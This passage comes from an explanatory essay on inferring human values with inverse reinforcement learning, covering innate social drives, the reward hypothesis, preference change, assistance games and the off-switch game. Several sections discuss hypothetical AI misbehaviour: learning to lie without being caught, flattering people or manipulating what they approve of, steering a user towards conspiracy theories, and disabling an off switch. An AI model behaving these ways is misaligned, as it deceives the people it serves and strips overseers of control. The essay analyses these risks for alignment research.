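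The best evidence that social wants start in the steering subsystem comes from rodents. Marblestone cites Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the mouse to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that helps control mating. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone takes this as a sign that evolution put many detailed instructions there. That is plausible, but these regions also regulate functions such as breathing and body temperature, which may need specialised cells too.

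Byrnes also argues more generally that a cortex without innate rewards could predict what will happen but would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. He compares it to MuZero with the reward set to zero at all times, which would act at random forever and would never come to value justice. This shows at most that a learner needs some source of reward. It doesn't show that any of the rewards are social, since a child might come to care about other people because they bring food and comfort. Byrnes has to rely on the evidence from rodents to show that some rewards are social.

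Other researchers reject the idea that the cortex starts out untrained and think evolution gave it some concepts or abilities in advance. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, they include most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, as well as Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped develop the theory of inverse planning. If they are right, the reward function is only part of what people inherit, and researchers who recovered all of it would still be missing these concepts or abilities.

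### How an innate circuit responds to a learned concept

Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, and you feel a rush of pleasure. If Jun had told you that Fang thinks you're cute, you might have felt nothing. Your genes can't contain a rule about Xiu. Your cortex stores what you know about her as unlabeled patterns of activity, which differ from one person to the next. Yet one of these patterns has to trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*, the subject of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of his essay.

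His solution relies on small learning circuits that he calls *short-term predictors* or "Thought Assessors". Each receives many signals from the cortex and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as alarm. When the reaction comes, the predictor compares it with its prediction and adjusts its connections to reduce the error.

For example, suppose that a predictor adds up the weights of all the patterns that are active, and then changes each of those weights by a quarter of the error. All the weights start at zero. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

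| Event | Alarm predicted | Actual alarm | "Spider" weight afterwards | "Basement" weight afterwards | "Garden" weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider in the basement | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The basement without a spider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| A spider in the garden | 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

After three events, the spider pattern already has the largest weight. The predictor has learned only that alarm tends to follow the pattern, not what the pattern means. In Byrnes's model, the prediction can also trigger the reaction by itself. When someone says there is a spider behind you, the word "spider" activates the pattern, and you feel alarm before you see anything.

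This works only if the right patterns are active at the right time. If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the predictor could learn to produce alarm at the thought of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests the steering subsystem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which drives out the daydream. He also suggests this kind of predictor learns only while a person is attending to what they see, so imagining a spider doesn't weaken the association between spiders and alarm.

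Marblestone describes an earlier computer model of how infants could build on simple innate cues. In 2012, Shimon Ullman and colleagues proposed that infants have a built-in detector for one thing making another move. The thing that causes the movement is often a hand, so the detector can teach the infant to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can recognise hands and faces can then learn which way someone is looking. The genes would have to specify only the simple initial cues.

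### From a colleague's distress to an offer of help

Byrnes's most detailed example is a circuit that produces compassion and spite. Suppose a commuter gets on the train and a colleague, Zoe, turns towards them, looking upset. The sketch works like this:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking respond to Zoe. They switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means, roughly, "thinking of another person".
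2. The commuter's eyes and attention turn to Zoe, so the cortex is now thinking about her.
3. For a fraction of a second, the signal shuts out the commuter's own bodily sensations. The part of the cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits the rest of the commuter's thoughts, in this case Zoe's distress.
4. A predictor that has learned to recognise the commuter's *own* displeasure responds to this pattern.
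5. The steering subsystem combines the two signals. Displeasure at a moment when "thinking of another person" is on means that somebody else is unhappy.
6. If the commuter's brain has classed Zoe as a friend, the result is a negative reward. If it has classed her as an enemy, the reward is positive.
7. The commuter learns to dislike the thought of Zoe being upset and to like plans that would cheer her up, such as offering to help.

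The commuter isn't personally in distress, so the prediction of displeasure is wrong. If the predictor learned from that error, it would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings. Byrnes therefore assumes in step 4 that it learns only while the commuter is paying attention to their own body.

The size of the reward also depends on *arousal*, the body's level of alertness, which rises when an encounter seems important. Byrnes presents the circuit as diagrams, but a simple formula captures the main idea:

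reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and pleasure from −1 for misery to +1 for delight.

| Who is upset | Arousal | Friendship | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour the commuter likes | 0.3 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.24 |
| A boss the commuter likes | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.72 |
| A rival the commuter hates | 0.9 | −0.8 | −1 | +0.72 |

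#### The wish to be liked

Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want others to like them. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey", and the other person is usually thinking about you then. You therefore tend to get the reward when someone is pleased *with you*, and you learn to want that in particular. He considers this desire central to both seeking status and following norms.

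The theory seems to imply that the most compassionate people also care most about being liked, which doesn't match Byrnes's experience. He answers that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. This answer makes the theory harder to refute, because it can then fit almost any mixture of compassion and desire for approval. But it also suggests that people who are hard to excite, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. Byrnes says he hasn't checked this prediction.

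#### How much of this is established

Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels "pretty good" about how the circuit detects other people's feelings, but calls his examples of particular drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons carry the "thinking of another person" signal, though he guesses they are in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. He suggests finding them by locating an innate face detector and then studying the places it sends signals to, one by one.

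The animal evidence is consistent with the sketch but doesn't support it strongly. In one experiment, rats freed a trapped companion, but only when they were on friendly terms. Byrnes points out that the rats could do this without reading their companion's feelings, because they might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding to hear. He also looked for evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, as the spite half of the circuit would make them do, but found no evidence for or against it.

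### From drives to particular wants

Even a correct account of the drives would leave most of a person's wants unexplained. Byrnes uses the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have come to love wine because people he admires love it, and he enjoys the thought of their approval. Or he may have liked the taste first, then admired other people who shared his enthusiasm, and then become proud of being like them. Either way, evolution gave Bob a taste for some flavours and a wish for approval, and his experiences turned these into a love of wine and pride in being a connoisseur.

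*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into three parts: the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, it uses seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems are mostly in the deeper parts of the brain.

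Sarma and Hay hope that this shared basis will make human conflicts look less deep. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may like spices and the second noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant would suit both. Many disagreements between cultures might similarly be about how to satisfy the same drives. But the restaurant is an easy case because both friends can have what they want. When two people both want to be in charge, sharing the same drive makes their conflict worse.

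Their more practical suggestion is to use mammalian values as the starting point for IRL. As earlier sections showed, no amount of behaviour can separate reward functions that fit it equally well, so the observer needs other information. Knowledge of innate drives could supply some of it. For example, people are born disliking discomfort and hunger, which could easily lead them to dislike long journeys, but nobody is born disliking boarding direct trains. An observer who knew this would have a reason to prefer the minutes reward to the boarding reward, even though both fit the commuter's ticket data perfectly.

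Using the idea in Bayesian IRL, however, requires turning it into probabilities, which Sarma and Hay don't do. An observer can't tell from a list that includes "care" how likely a particular person is to value a stranger's comfort over ten minutes of their own time. People also acquire unusual preferences. Someone who once had a frightening experience on a direct train might dislike boarding one, so the observer couldn't give that explanation a probability of zero.

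### Designing a reward function for a machine

Byrnes wants to understand human drives mainly so that programmers can put similar ones in the reward function of an AI that learns as the brain does. The choice of reward function greatly affects what an AI learns. For example, a program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing will learn to win, but it will learn to lose if the two numbers are swapped.

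Byrnes thinks researchers have neglected this choice. By his estimate, a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest covers how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, with thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and almost none on what it finds rewarding. In 2025 he called for a new field of "reward function design". *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists IRL among the field's few existing ideas, along with rewards for curiosity, though Byrnes doubts IRL will solve the problems that worry him most.

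Marblestone makes a similar case. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two. He expects neuroscience to contribute most to training signals, and suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. But he thinks this would take several years and very large brain-mapping projects. He also thinks that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

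Programmers can easily choose a reward function that seems right but rewards the wrong behaviour. If they penalise an AI for lying, for example, the penalty can apply only when somebody notices the lie, so it effectively penalises getting caught. A capable system might learn to be honest, or it might learn to lie without being detected.

#### Sympathy and approval

In 2026 Byrnes considered what might happen if programmers gave a machine versions of two human drives, a reward for other people's pleasure and a reward for their approval. He expects the first, on its own, to produce a machine that pursues people's pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table and giving them heroin. People who feel sympathy don't usually do this, which Byrnes attributes to the second drive, because it leads people to respect each other's wishes and take pride in behaving well.

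A machine that seeks immediate approval may flatter people, and one that seeks lasting approval may try to change what people approve of. Human honesty might depend on a small chance of getting caught, which a very powerful machine wouldn't face. But people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to despise them for it. Byrnes concludes that pride in acting on principle can survive a large difference in power, but only if the designers set up the drives correctly, and he doesn't yet know how to do that reliably.

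Copying human drives exactly wouldn't be enough to give a machine human values, because people also grow up in human bodies, among other people, at human speed. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* compares programmers to parents whose children move to a distant city. The children often drop the habits they learned at home and adopt others that suit them better. Byrnes expects a machine to do the same if it keeps learning, so its behaviour would eventually depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on its early training.

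### Drives that produce cruelty

One objection to this approach is that human drives also make people cruel. In Byrnes's sketch, changing one sign turns compassion into pleasure at another person's pain. He also suspects that people have an innate drive to be feared, which would lead some to seek dominance for its own sake. Panksepp and Biven's list includes rage alongside care.

Byrnes doesn't propose to copy all of this. The simplest change would be to fix the friendship value in the machine's circuit so it is always positive, which would rule out spite. But in the sketch, the machine recognises feelings in others using a predictor trained on its own feelings, so a machine that had never felt spite might not notice when someone else was acting out of it. Byrnes considers giving the machine a little spite, perhaps only during training, or finding a way to recognise emotions that doesn't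 depend on having them.

Removing spite wouldn't remove indifference. People can avoid discomfort at someone else's suffering by not thinking of them as a person, so that their innate drive to care about others isn't triggered. A machine with the same drive could make this mistake about some humans, or make the opposite mistake and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Designers would have to decide whom the machine should care about, and the human reward function is an unreliable guide, because people have disagreed about this throughout history.

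### Values from language and culture

Beren Millidge, another researcher who connects neuroscience with alignment, thinks that people learn their values mainly through language and culture. On this view, someone who cares about justice learned the concept, and the idea that it is good, from hearing other people talk about it. Innate drives matter for hunger and pain but have much less influence on the values people argue about.

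Differences between cultures support Millidge's view. People in every society have much the same hypothalamus, but societies have disagreed about slavery, revenge and the treatment of animals. Shared innate drives can't explain those differences by themselves. Opinion in a single society can also change within a generation, which is far too fast for evolution to be the cause.

Byrnes agrees that a person's moral compass owes a lot to what others have said and thought. But he can still ask why a child adopts the values that adults talk about, since children hear many opinions and don't come to care about most of them. His answer is that children want the approval of people who matter to them, and that this want is innate. The cultural and innate explanations could therefore both be partly right, with culture supplying most of the content of people's values and innate drives making people care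 about them.

Millidge and Byrnes do recommend different research. If Millidge is right, a person who wants to know what humans value should study what people say and write, and a complete map of the hypothalamus would leave most of the question unanswered. On Byrnes's view, a system that learned all of human culture from text could describe every human value and still have no reason to act on any of them, unless its training also gave it one. Sarma and Hay propose something between the two, a machine that starts with mammalian drives and then refines its model of human values by studying literature, films and the internet.

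### Whether the brain has a reward function

Some neuroscientists doubt that "reward function" is a good description of anything in the brain. Byrnes disagrees with one of them, Eli Sennesh. By Byrnes's account, Sennesh objects that "reward" suggests something that comes from the environment, whereas the brain has to construct its own signals. He also objects to the implication that the brain maximises a discounted sum of future rewards.

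Part of this dispute is about what "reinforcement learning" means. In psychology, it can mean any process in which an animal repeats what worked and avoids what didn't. This definition is so broad that it could include an experiment in which the legs of decapitated insects learned to stay bent when straightening them led to an electric shock. If that counts as reinforcement learning, it isn't surprising that human brains do it too, and the fact that they do is only weak evidence that people have anything like the reward function R in an IRL algorithm.

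The objection to discounted sums is more fundamental, because nearly all the IRL methods in earlier sections assume that people maximise a discounted sum of rewards. If the brain doesn't work that way, an inferred reward function may still summarise a person's behaviour, but it wouldn't describe a part of the brain. Byrnes's programme depends less on this assumption, because it requires only that innate circuits make people want some things and avoid others. Researchers could study those circuits without knowing exactly how the brain adds up future rewards.

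A single reward function is a simplification even in Byrnes's own model. He suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of predictors, only one of which tracks how good or bad a thought is overall. Others predict things like goosebumps, crying or running away. Marblestone points to the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. Copying such a system would require knowing what each signal does as well as which outcomes the animal likes.

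### What the approach assumes about AI

Byrnes's plan for AI works only if the machine learns from rewards in much the same way as a brain. The machine needs a place in the code for the reward function, a system that keeps learning, and something like the predictors that connect innate signals to learned concepts. Marblestone acknowledges that if large language models are enough for general AI, Byrnes's model of the brain won't contribute much to AI safety. Byrnes treats language models as outside the scope of his series. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

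So as a design for AI, this work depends more on architecture than IRL is supposed to. Knowledge of the drives could still help a machine of any design infer what people want, as Sarma and Hay suggest. For example, ticket data can't show whether the commuter, who has never had the power to delay 300 other passengers, would mind doing so. But an observer who knows that people tend to dislike the distress of anyone they don't regard as an enemy has some reason to think the commuter would mind.

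It is harder to say how much they would mind. In Byrnes's sketch, the circuit responds to the person someone is thinking about at the moment. It might react strongly to one angry passenger on the platform and hardly at all to the other 299, whom the commuter never sees. Most people would agree on reflection that the other 299 matter too, but they would have learned that from something other than the circuit.

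## Whether a reward function can represent what people value

Every method so far searches for a reward function on the assumption that one exists. This assumption is step P3 of the argument for architecture independence. Reinforcement learning researchers call the general version the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton stated it as the claim that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

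### When preferences add up to a reward function

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and over lotteries between histories. They ask when a *Markov* reward function can express those preferences. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, as the rewards in earlier sections did. The answer is that the preferences must satisfy five axioms:

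- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1, which may depend on that step.

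The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that they guarantee a utility function u. Here u scores whole histories. The fifth axiom makes it possible to split that score into steps:

u(first step, then the rest) = r(first step) + γ(first step) · u(the rest)

This is the discounted sum from the first section, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) studies similar axioms and warns IRL users that a reward function may not capture a person's preferences if those preferences violate the axioms.

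### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward function at all. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. A domestic version is two friends who eat out on Monday and Tuesday. One likes the cafe and the other likes the noodle shop, so they want to go to each place once, in either order. A reward function for this goal would have to meet two conditions:

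1. "Cafe, then noodles" must beat "cafe, then cafe". Monday is the same in both, so noodles on Tuesday must have a higher reward than the cafe on Tuesday.
2. "Noodles, then cafe" must beat "noodles, then noodles". So the cafe on Tuesday must have a higher reward than noodles on Tuesday.

No pair of numbers satisfies both. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both of Tuesday's rewards by the same factor. The friends' goal violates the fifth axiom, which allows Monday's dinner to weaken their preference about Tuesday but not to reverse it.

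An observer who applied IRL to the friends could get a wrong answer without noticing. If the friends start at the cafe in half of all weeks, they also go to each place on half of all Tuesdays. Under the Boltzmann model, equal frequencies mean equal value, so the observer would conclude that the friends don't care where they eat. A machine that relied on this conclusion might book the noodle shop for both nights.

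A reward function can express the goal if the state records what happened earlier. If "Tuesday after the cafe" and "Tuesday after noodles" are different states, the reward can be 1 for switching. The state can even contain the entire history. The first four axioms are then enough, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises u.

But letting the reward depend on more of the past makes the ambiguity of IRL worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples better, or may assign a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. A utility function over whole histories can express either explanation, and both fit the purchases.

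It is hard to say how often human goals have this problem. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and nearly every setting had some sets that no reward function could express, but random sets of policies aren't much like human goals. Keeping a promise is a more realistic example of the problem, because what a person should do today depends on what they said last week. An observer can handle promises by adding "has promised" to the state, but must know in advance that promises matter.

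Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This result matters more for human values than the example of the friends' dinner does, because people hope to reuse a reward function from one environment in another.

### Limits and incomparable values

The other axioms can fail too. Suppose a commuter wants the fastest journey that makes them late on no more than one morning in 20. The train takes 50 minutes and is always on time. The bus takes 40 minutes but makes them late one morning in ten, so they take the train. Then a colleague starts driving them to work on half of all mornings and is never late. If the commuter takes the bus on the other mornings, they will be late on one morning in 20 overall, so they switch to the bus.

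This violates independence, because the lifts changed the choice on mornings without a lift. Under a reward function, being late is as bad as some fixed number of minutes of travel, and the bus is worth taking if that number is below 100, with or without the colleague's lifts. An observer would infer a number above 100 from the first set of mornings and below 100 from the second. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form, which maximise one quantity subject to a limit on the average of another, can also violate continuity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives or a sensitivity to risk.

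Completeness raises a more philosophical problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If the options were equally good, adding £100 to one would make it better than the other, and for many people it wouldn't. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies which found that people have such gaps. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without preferential gaps.

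When a person has never formed a view about how to trade freedom for security, an observer using IRL will still infer a preference from their choice. If they emigrate, the observer records that security matters more to them than freedom. A machine that used this record could push them towards security in later decisions.

Some theorists reply that a rational person would close the gaps in their preferences, because others could exploit them. Suppose someone has no preference between jobs A and B. They might swap A for B, then swap B for A at £100 less pay, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can prevent this by never accepting an offer worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule would refuse the second swap, so they can keep the gap without being exploited in this way. This seems right, so an observer can't assume that a thoughtful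 person has complete preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the single reward function with a three-stage model. A person first evaluates each option by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weighs those standards against each other where willing to do so, and then decides. Some pairs of options may stay unranked. This model is more realistic, but an observer has to infer more unknowns from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little, and suggest using what language models have learned about the meaning of words like "honest" and "helpful".

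### Wanting something as a means

Even a complete ranking of outcomes would not include a person's reasons for ranking them that way. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. The paper proposes that an outcome's value to a person is how much they value it for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things they value.

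Say that Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Being vaccinated is worth nothing to her in itself, so its value is

0 + [0.04 × (−100) − 0.10 × (−100)] = 6

An IRL algorithm that observes Miriam getting her injection might assign the reward of 6 to being vaccinated. A machine with that reward function would vaccinate her even if she turned out to be immune, and would get no reward for suggesting other ways of avoiding the flu.

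de Font-Reaulx blames the way IRL represents values, but the objection applies more to utility functions than to reward functions. If the observer's model includes catching the flu as a state, a reward function can put −100 there and nothing on the injection, and the 6 appears in the value function. So IRL can express the difference between means and ends, though behaviour often doesn't reveal it, as with the clock.

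De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He has never observed Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He only has to assume that the cousin values health and knows what scorpions do. He thinks a machine could predict people's attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes in the same way. This is plausible because catastrophes damage nearly everything people care about. The method is less helpful for the commuter who could hold up a train carrying 300 passengers, because the answer depends on how much the commuter cares about strangers, which is one of the basic values the method has to start from.

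### Values that change, and machines that change them

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose reward functions change over time. Its model replaces R with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. The machine's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores each showing at −100. But seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Over three steps, the best action depends on which Bob keeps the score:

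| Whose preferences count | Showing them three times | Doing nothing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 | Show them |

A system that learns a reward function once and then pursues it, as in the usual plan for IRL, matches the first row. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time matches the second, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the third, because people rate an answer after reading it and the answer may have influenced them.

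The first row gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but earlier preferences aren't always the right ones. If the machine offered exercise classes that Bob dreads now but would come to love, the numbers could be the same, and many people would favor his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write while he scored every step at −10.

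In the labyrinth experiments, an observer could account for a mouse's changing wants by including thirst in its state. This doesn't work for Bob, because even if the state records that he has become a conspiracy theorist, someone still has to decide whether the scores he gives afterwards should count.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for making this decision. Each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the machine can do very little. One cautious rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. The comparison assumes that the machine already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so even perfect IRL wouldn't solve the problem. The problem also weakens P1, the claim that human values are a fact about people and not about machines.

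In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that influence is unavoidable, so a rule that favours inaction is of little practical use. They would let a machine pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but restrict how it may change the person. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. One restriction is that the total conflict between these layers over time must stay below a set limit. A machine could exceed that limit by helping someone earn more for their family if the extra work meant they never saw the family.

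Another restriction is that the person must endorse the outcome afterwards. By itself, this would allow converting Bob, because the converted Bob is delighted. The proposal therefore depends on its separate limit on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch with no experiments, and leave open how to measure conflict between layers and how much of it to allow. Their framework states the question more fully than Carroll and colleagues' does, but someone still has to make the hard judgement about which influence counts as manipulation.

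Some changes of mind are easier to handle. Someone who stops smoking after learning about the risks is better informed than before, and a machine could reasonably act on what a person would want if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish such cases from changes in which neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed, as when a person takes up a new way of life.

### One task or all of a person's values

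How serious these objections are depends on what the observer is trying to learn. Christiano distinguishes *narrow* from *ambitious* value learning. In the narrow kind, the observer tries to learn what someone wants in one task, such as planning a trip. In the ambitious kind, it tries to learn everything the person values, well enough for a powerful machine to act on those values in any situation.

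| Objection | Narrow | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| What people want can depend on the past | The designer can add the few relevant facts to the state | Nobody can list every promise and debt in advance |
| People set limits that have no fixed price | The designer can state the limit separately | People may discover a limit only when they reach it |
| Some values are incomparable | People usually accept a trade-off, such as price against quality | Choices like emigration may have no exchange rate |
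| Means can look like ends | It does little harm while circumstances stay the same | A powerful machine would create new circumstances |
| Values change | It matters little if the task is short and the machine barely influences the person | Someone must choose which version of the person counts |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries and solving maths homework, but reject them for an assistant that works with someone for years across all areas of life. If such an assistant maximised the total of many narrow reward functions, and got more reward from grocery orders than from tax returns, it would have an incentive to talk the user out of asking for help with taxes. They suggest aiming for the standards of a good assistant instead, much as people expect a doctor or a teacher to meet the standards of their role.

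The obvious way to combine many people's values is to add up their reward functions, which requires a common scale that behaviour doesn't reveal. Under the Boltzmann model, an observer can't separate how much people care from how reliably they choose, and so can't tell how much weight to give a minute of the commuter's time relative to a minute of a passenger's. People would also have a reason to exaggerate if they knew a machine was adding up their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer rules that people with different values could agree on, with different rules for different AI systems. This avoids the need for a common scale, but people then have to reach an agreement.

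### A model that need not be literally true

Defenders of IRL can accept much of this and reply that a reward function is a modelling tool. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reward hypothesis was originally meant to help people think about goals. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as a language for telling an agent what to do, without settling what a goal is. Bowling and colleagues add that irrational behaviour doesn't prove that the goals behind it are irrational. A person might violate the axioms only by mistake. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility functions can be useful approximations, partly because they are compact. A full list of someone's preferences between possible futures would be impossibly long and would give no guidance in a new situation.

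The reply works well for Google Maps. The large reward for the gated road in Nottingham didn't reflect how much people valued that road, but it improved the routes. The developers could confirm the improvement by checking the routes against millions of further trips. Nobody has a comparable check for a reward function that is supposed to cover all of a person's values, including their attitudes to situations they have never faced.

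The reply also weakens the case for reusing one reward function in any machine. A modelling tool's value depends on how well it suits a particular use, so developers would have to retest the reward function whenever a new machine used it for something else.

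## Acting under uncertainty about what people want

The ticket data can't show whether the commuter would want a machine to hold the connecting train if that delayed 300 other passengers. A machine that adopts a single reward function may hold the train without asking, but one that keeps every reward function that fits the data has a reason to ask the commuter first.

In Stuart Russell's research programme, the machine's goal is therefore to serve the person's true reward function, about which it stays uncertain, rather than to pursue a fixed estimate of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in the simpler plan of watching people, inferring their reward function and adopting it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learned that someone wants coffee in the morning would then want coffee for itself.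 The second, which is harder to fix, is that the plan assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is than to make the coffee efficiently while it watches.

Uncertainty about what people want changes what a machine does only if the machine can still learn more, or if its designers make it avoid risks. Otherwise, its best policy is the one that suits the average of the possible reward functions, so it behaves exactly like a machine that is certain of that average and is no more careful.

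### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment. The game has the states, transitions and discount factor of a Markov decision process, but each player has their own set of actions. The reward for a step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's, and θ stands for what the person wants. Both players receive this same reward. Only the person knows θ, and the machine starts with a prior over its possible values.

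| | Plain IRL | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Pursues their own reward as if alone | Can also teach and correct the machine |
| What the machine does | Watches, then acts | Can ask questions and act while it learns |
| What happens to the estimate | The machine may treat it as final | It stays uncertain and changes with new evidence |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a small office-supplies factory. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

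| The person makes | Worth | The machine then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. A machine using IRL would then infer that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and make only staples. By making one of each instead, the person loses 0.02 in reward now and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the machine would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

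People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have a reason to break the assumption most IRL relies on. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations chosen for teaching gave the machine a better estimate of the reward function than efficient ones. The machine benefited even though it was running ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which doesn't account for teaching.

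Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a planning problem in which one decision-maker can't see part of the state. This is easier than the general problem for two players with private information, but still very hard. The result also assumes that the person and the machine can agree on their policies beforehand. This matters because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the machine should conclude from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

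### When a machine should accept being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A machine can act at once, which amounts to disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Let the plan be to hold the train. The machine thinks this is worth +10 to the commuter with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

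- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Waiting for a commuter who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because they stop the plan whenever it is bad.
- Waiting for a commuter who judges rightly nine times in ten is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−10) = 5.
- Waiting for one who judges rightly six times in ten is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−10) = 2, the same as acting.

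The machine waits because the commuter's decision carries information about what the commuter wants, so it needs no instinct for obedience. It would ask whenever the gain from asking is greater than the penalty for asking. If the commuter is right nine times in ten, it would accept a penalty of up to 3.

The next table repeats the sums for machines that are more confident in the plan.

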